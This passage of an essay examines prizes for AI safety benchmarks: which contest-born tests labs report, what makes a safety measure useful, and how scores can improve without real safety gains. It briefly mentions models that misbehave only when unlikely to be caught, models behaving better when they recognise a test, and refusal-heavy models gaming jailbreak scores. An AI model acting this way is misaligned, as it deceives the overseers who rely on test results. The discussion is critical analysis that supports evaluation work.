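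The finding about recency fits that explanation rather well, since new lines of work have more room to grow. The method also ties prizes to topics loosely, with about four topics for every award, so some of the growth may come from topics the committee never had in mind. 40% of prizewinning topics did no better than the topics they were matched with.

The farm machinery contests provide better evidence of cause because their prizes rotated on a fixed schedule. Together, the studies make it likely that prizes have some effect on what people work on. The 40% figure is best treated as an upper estimate of that effect for a typical scientific topic, and nobody has measured the effect for a frontier laboratory.

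### Safety scores that laboratories report

Laboratories have already included some safety tests from contests in their own publications. The Inverse Scaling Prize appears to have paid out only $55,000, yet OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, includes a chart for one of the winning tasks. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was a good one given the odds, even though it also knows how the bet turned out. Earlier models got worse at this as they grew larger, and OpenAI showed that GPT-4 reversed the trend.

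A closer parallel to the ARC Prize is the contest in which Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute paid people to attack AI agents. Gray Swan turned successful attacks into a standard test. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published the model's results on a Gray Swan test of such attacks, alongside results for rivals' models.

SafeBench is a less convincing case because one of its winners, the hacking test Cybench, was already coming into use when the judges chose it. Anthropic now reports Cybench scores for its models, but the American and British government institutes for AI safety had used the test on a Claude model in November 2024, three months before the contest closed.

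Another SafeBench winner, Poser, seems to have had much less influence on what laboratories report. It tests whether an investigator can tell a well-behaved model from one that misbehaves only when it is unlikely to get caught. That is arguably closer to the central worry of AI safety than hacking skill. But Poser scores detection methods, so a company can't use it to show that its new model is better than a rival's.

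### What a safety measure needs

The contrast between these tests suggests that a laboratory has to gain something from a good score. Companies that use AI agents to read email or handle payments care whether an attacker can hijack those agents. Few customers ask whether a model would deceive its developers. Pressure to score well on a measure of deception would have to come from regulators, employees or journalists, and the sponsor would have to make sure they understood the result.

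The measure must also be hard to game. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a jailbreak test, so the scorer must also check that the model is useful. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. ARC Prize keeps its official tasks hidden, but *ARC-AGI-3* argues that secrecy is no longer enough if the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones. A safety test would therefore need to include kinds of misbehaviour that no published example shows.

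Hidden tasks are expensive to produce. ARC Prize set up its own game studio and tested around 500 members of the public. It paid each participant $115 per session plus $5 for each game they completed, so the session fees alone came to at least $57,500. The test lasted less than six months before a model beat the human baseline on most levels. Chollet and colleagues say good benchmarks need a commitment from year to year. A safety sponsor who spends the whole budget on one purse will have nothing left for the next version.

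Finally, people have to trust the scorer when a laboratory complains. OpenAI's objection in July was reasonable, since customers can switch on the same memory features. ARC Prize kept its standard harness, added a second one for companies' own features and now labels the two results separately. A scorer that relied on one laboratory for money or access might have found it harder to keep publishing the lower score. Gray Swan's latest contest has this potential weakness because laboratories sponsor it.

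### Better scores without better safety

One objection is that laboratories will improve the score without solving the underlying problem. ARC-AGI-3 shows how easily this could happen. Changing the harness but not the model raised Astra's best result by 37 percentage points. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features. In one trial with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Banwait found that the model failed the first level of a game after 200 to 300 actions when it received the screen as a table of numbers, but finished the level in 12 to 24 actions when it received a picture.

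Readers rarely hear about details such as which harness a test used. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. On a safety test, a mistake like this could convince the public that a dangerous problem had almost disappeared.

A safety score can also rise because models are becoming more capable in general. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues, several of them at the Center for AI Safety, compared models' scores on a range of safety benchmarks with the models' general abilities. More capable models scored higher on many of the benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. A laboratory could raise its score on such a test by training a larger model, then present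 the improvement as progress on safety. The task in OpenAI's GPT-4 report may have the same weakness.

Before offering a prize for high scores on a safety test, a sponsor can run the test on a series of older and newer models. If the newer ones do better even though nobody has worked on the safety problem, the prize would mostly reward work that laboratories are already doing. The sponsor should look for a measure that stays flat or gets worse as models become more capable.

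New attacks are another way to check whether a laboratory has trained its model only to resist the attacks in an old test, because such a model should do noticeably worse against them. A contest is a cheap way to collect new attacks. One model's pool in Gray Swan's early contest paid $1.74 per successful attack, and at that price even a small purse could buy thousands.
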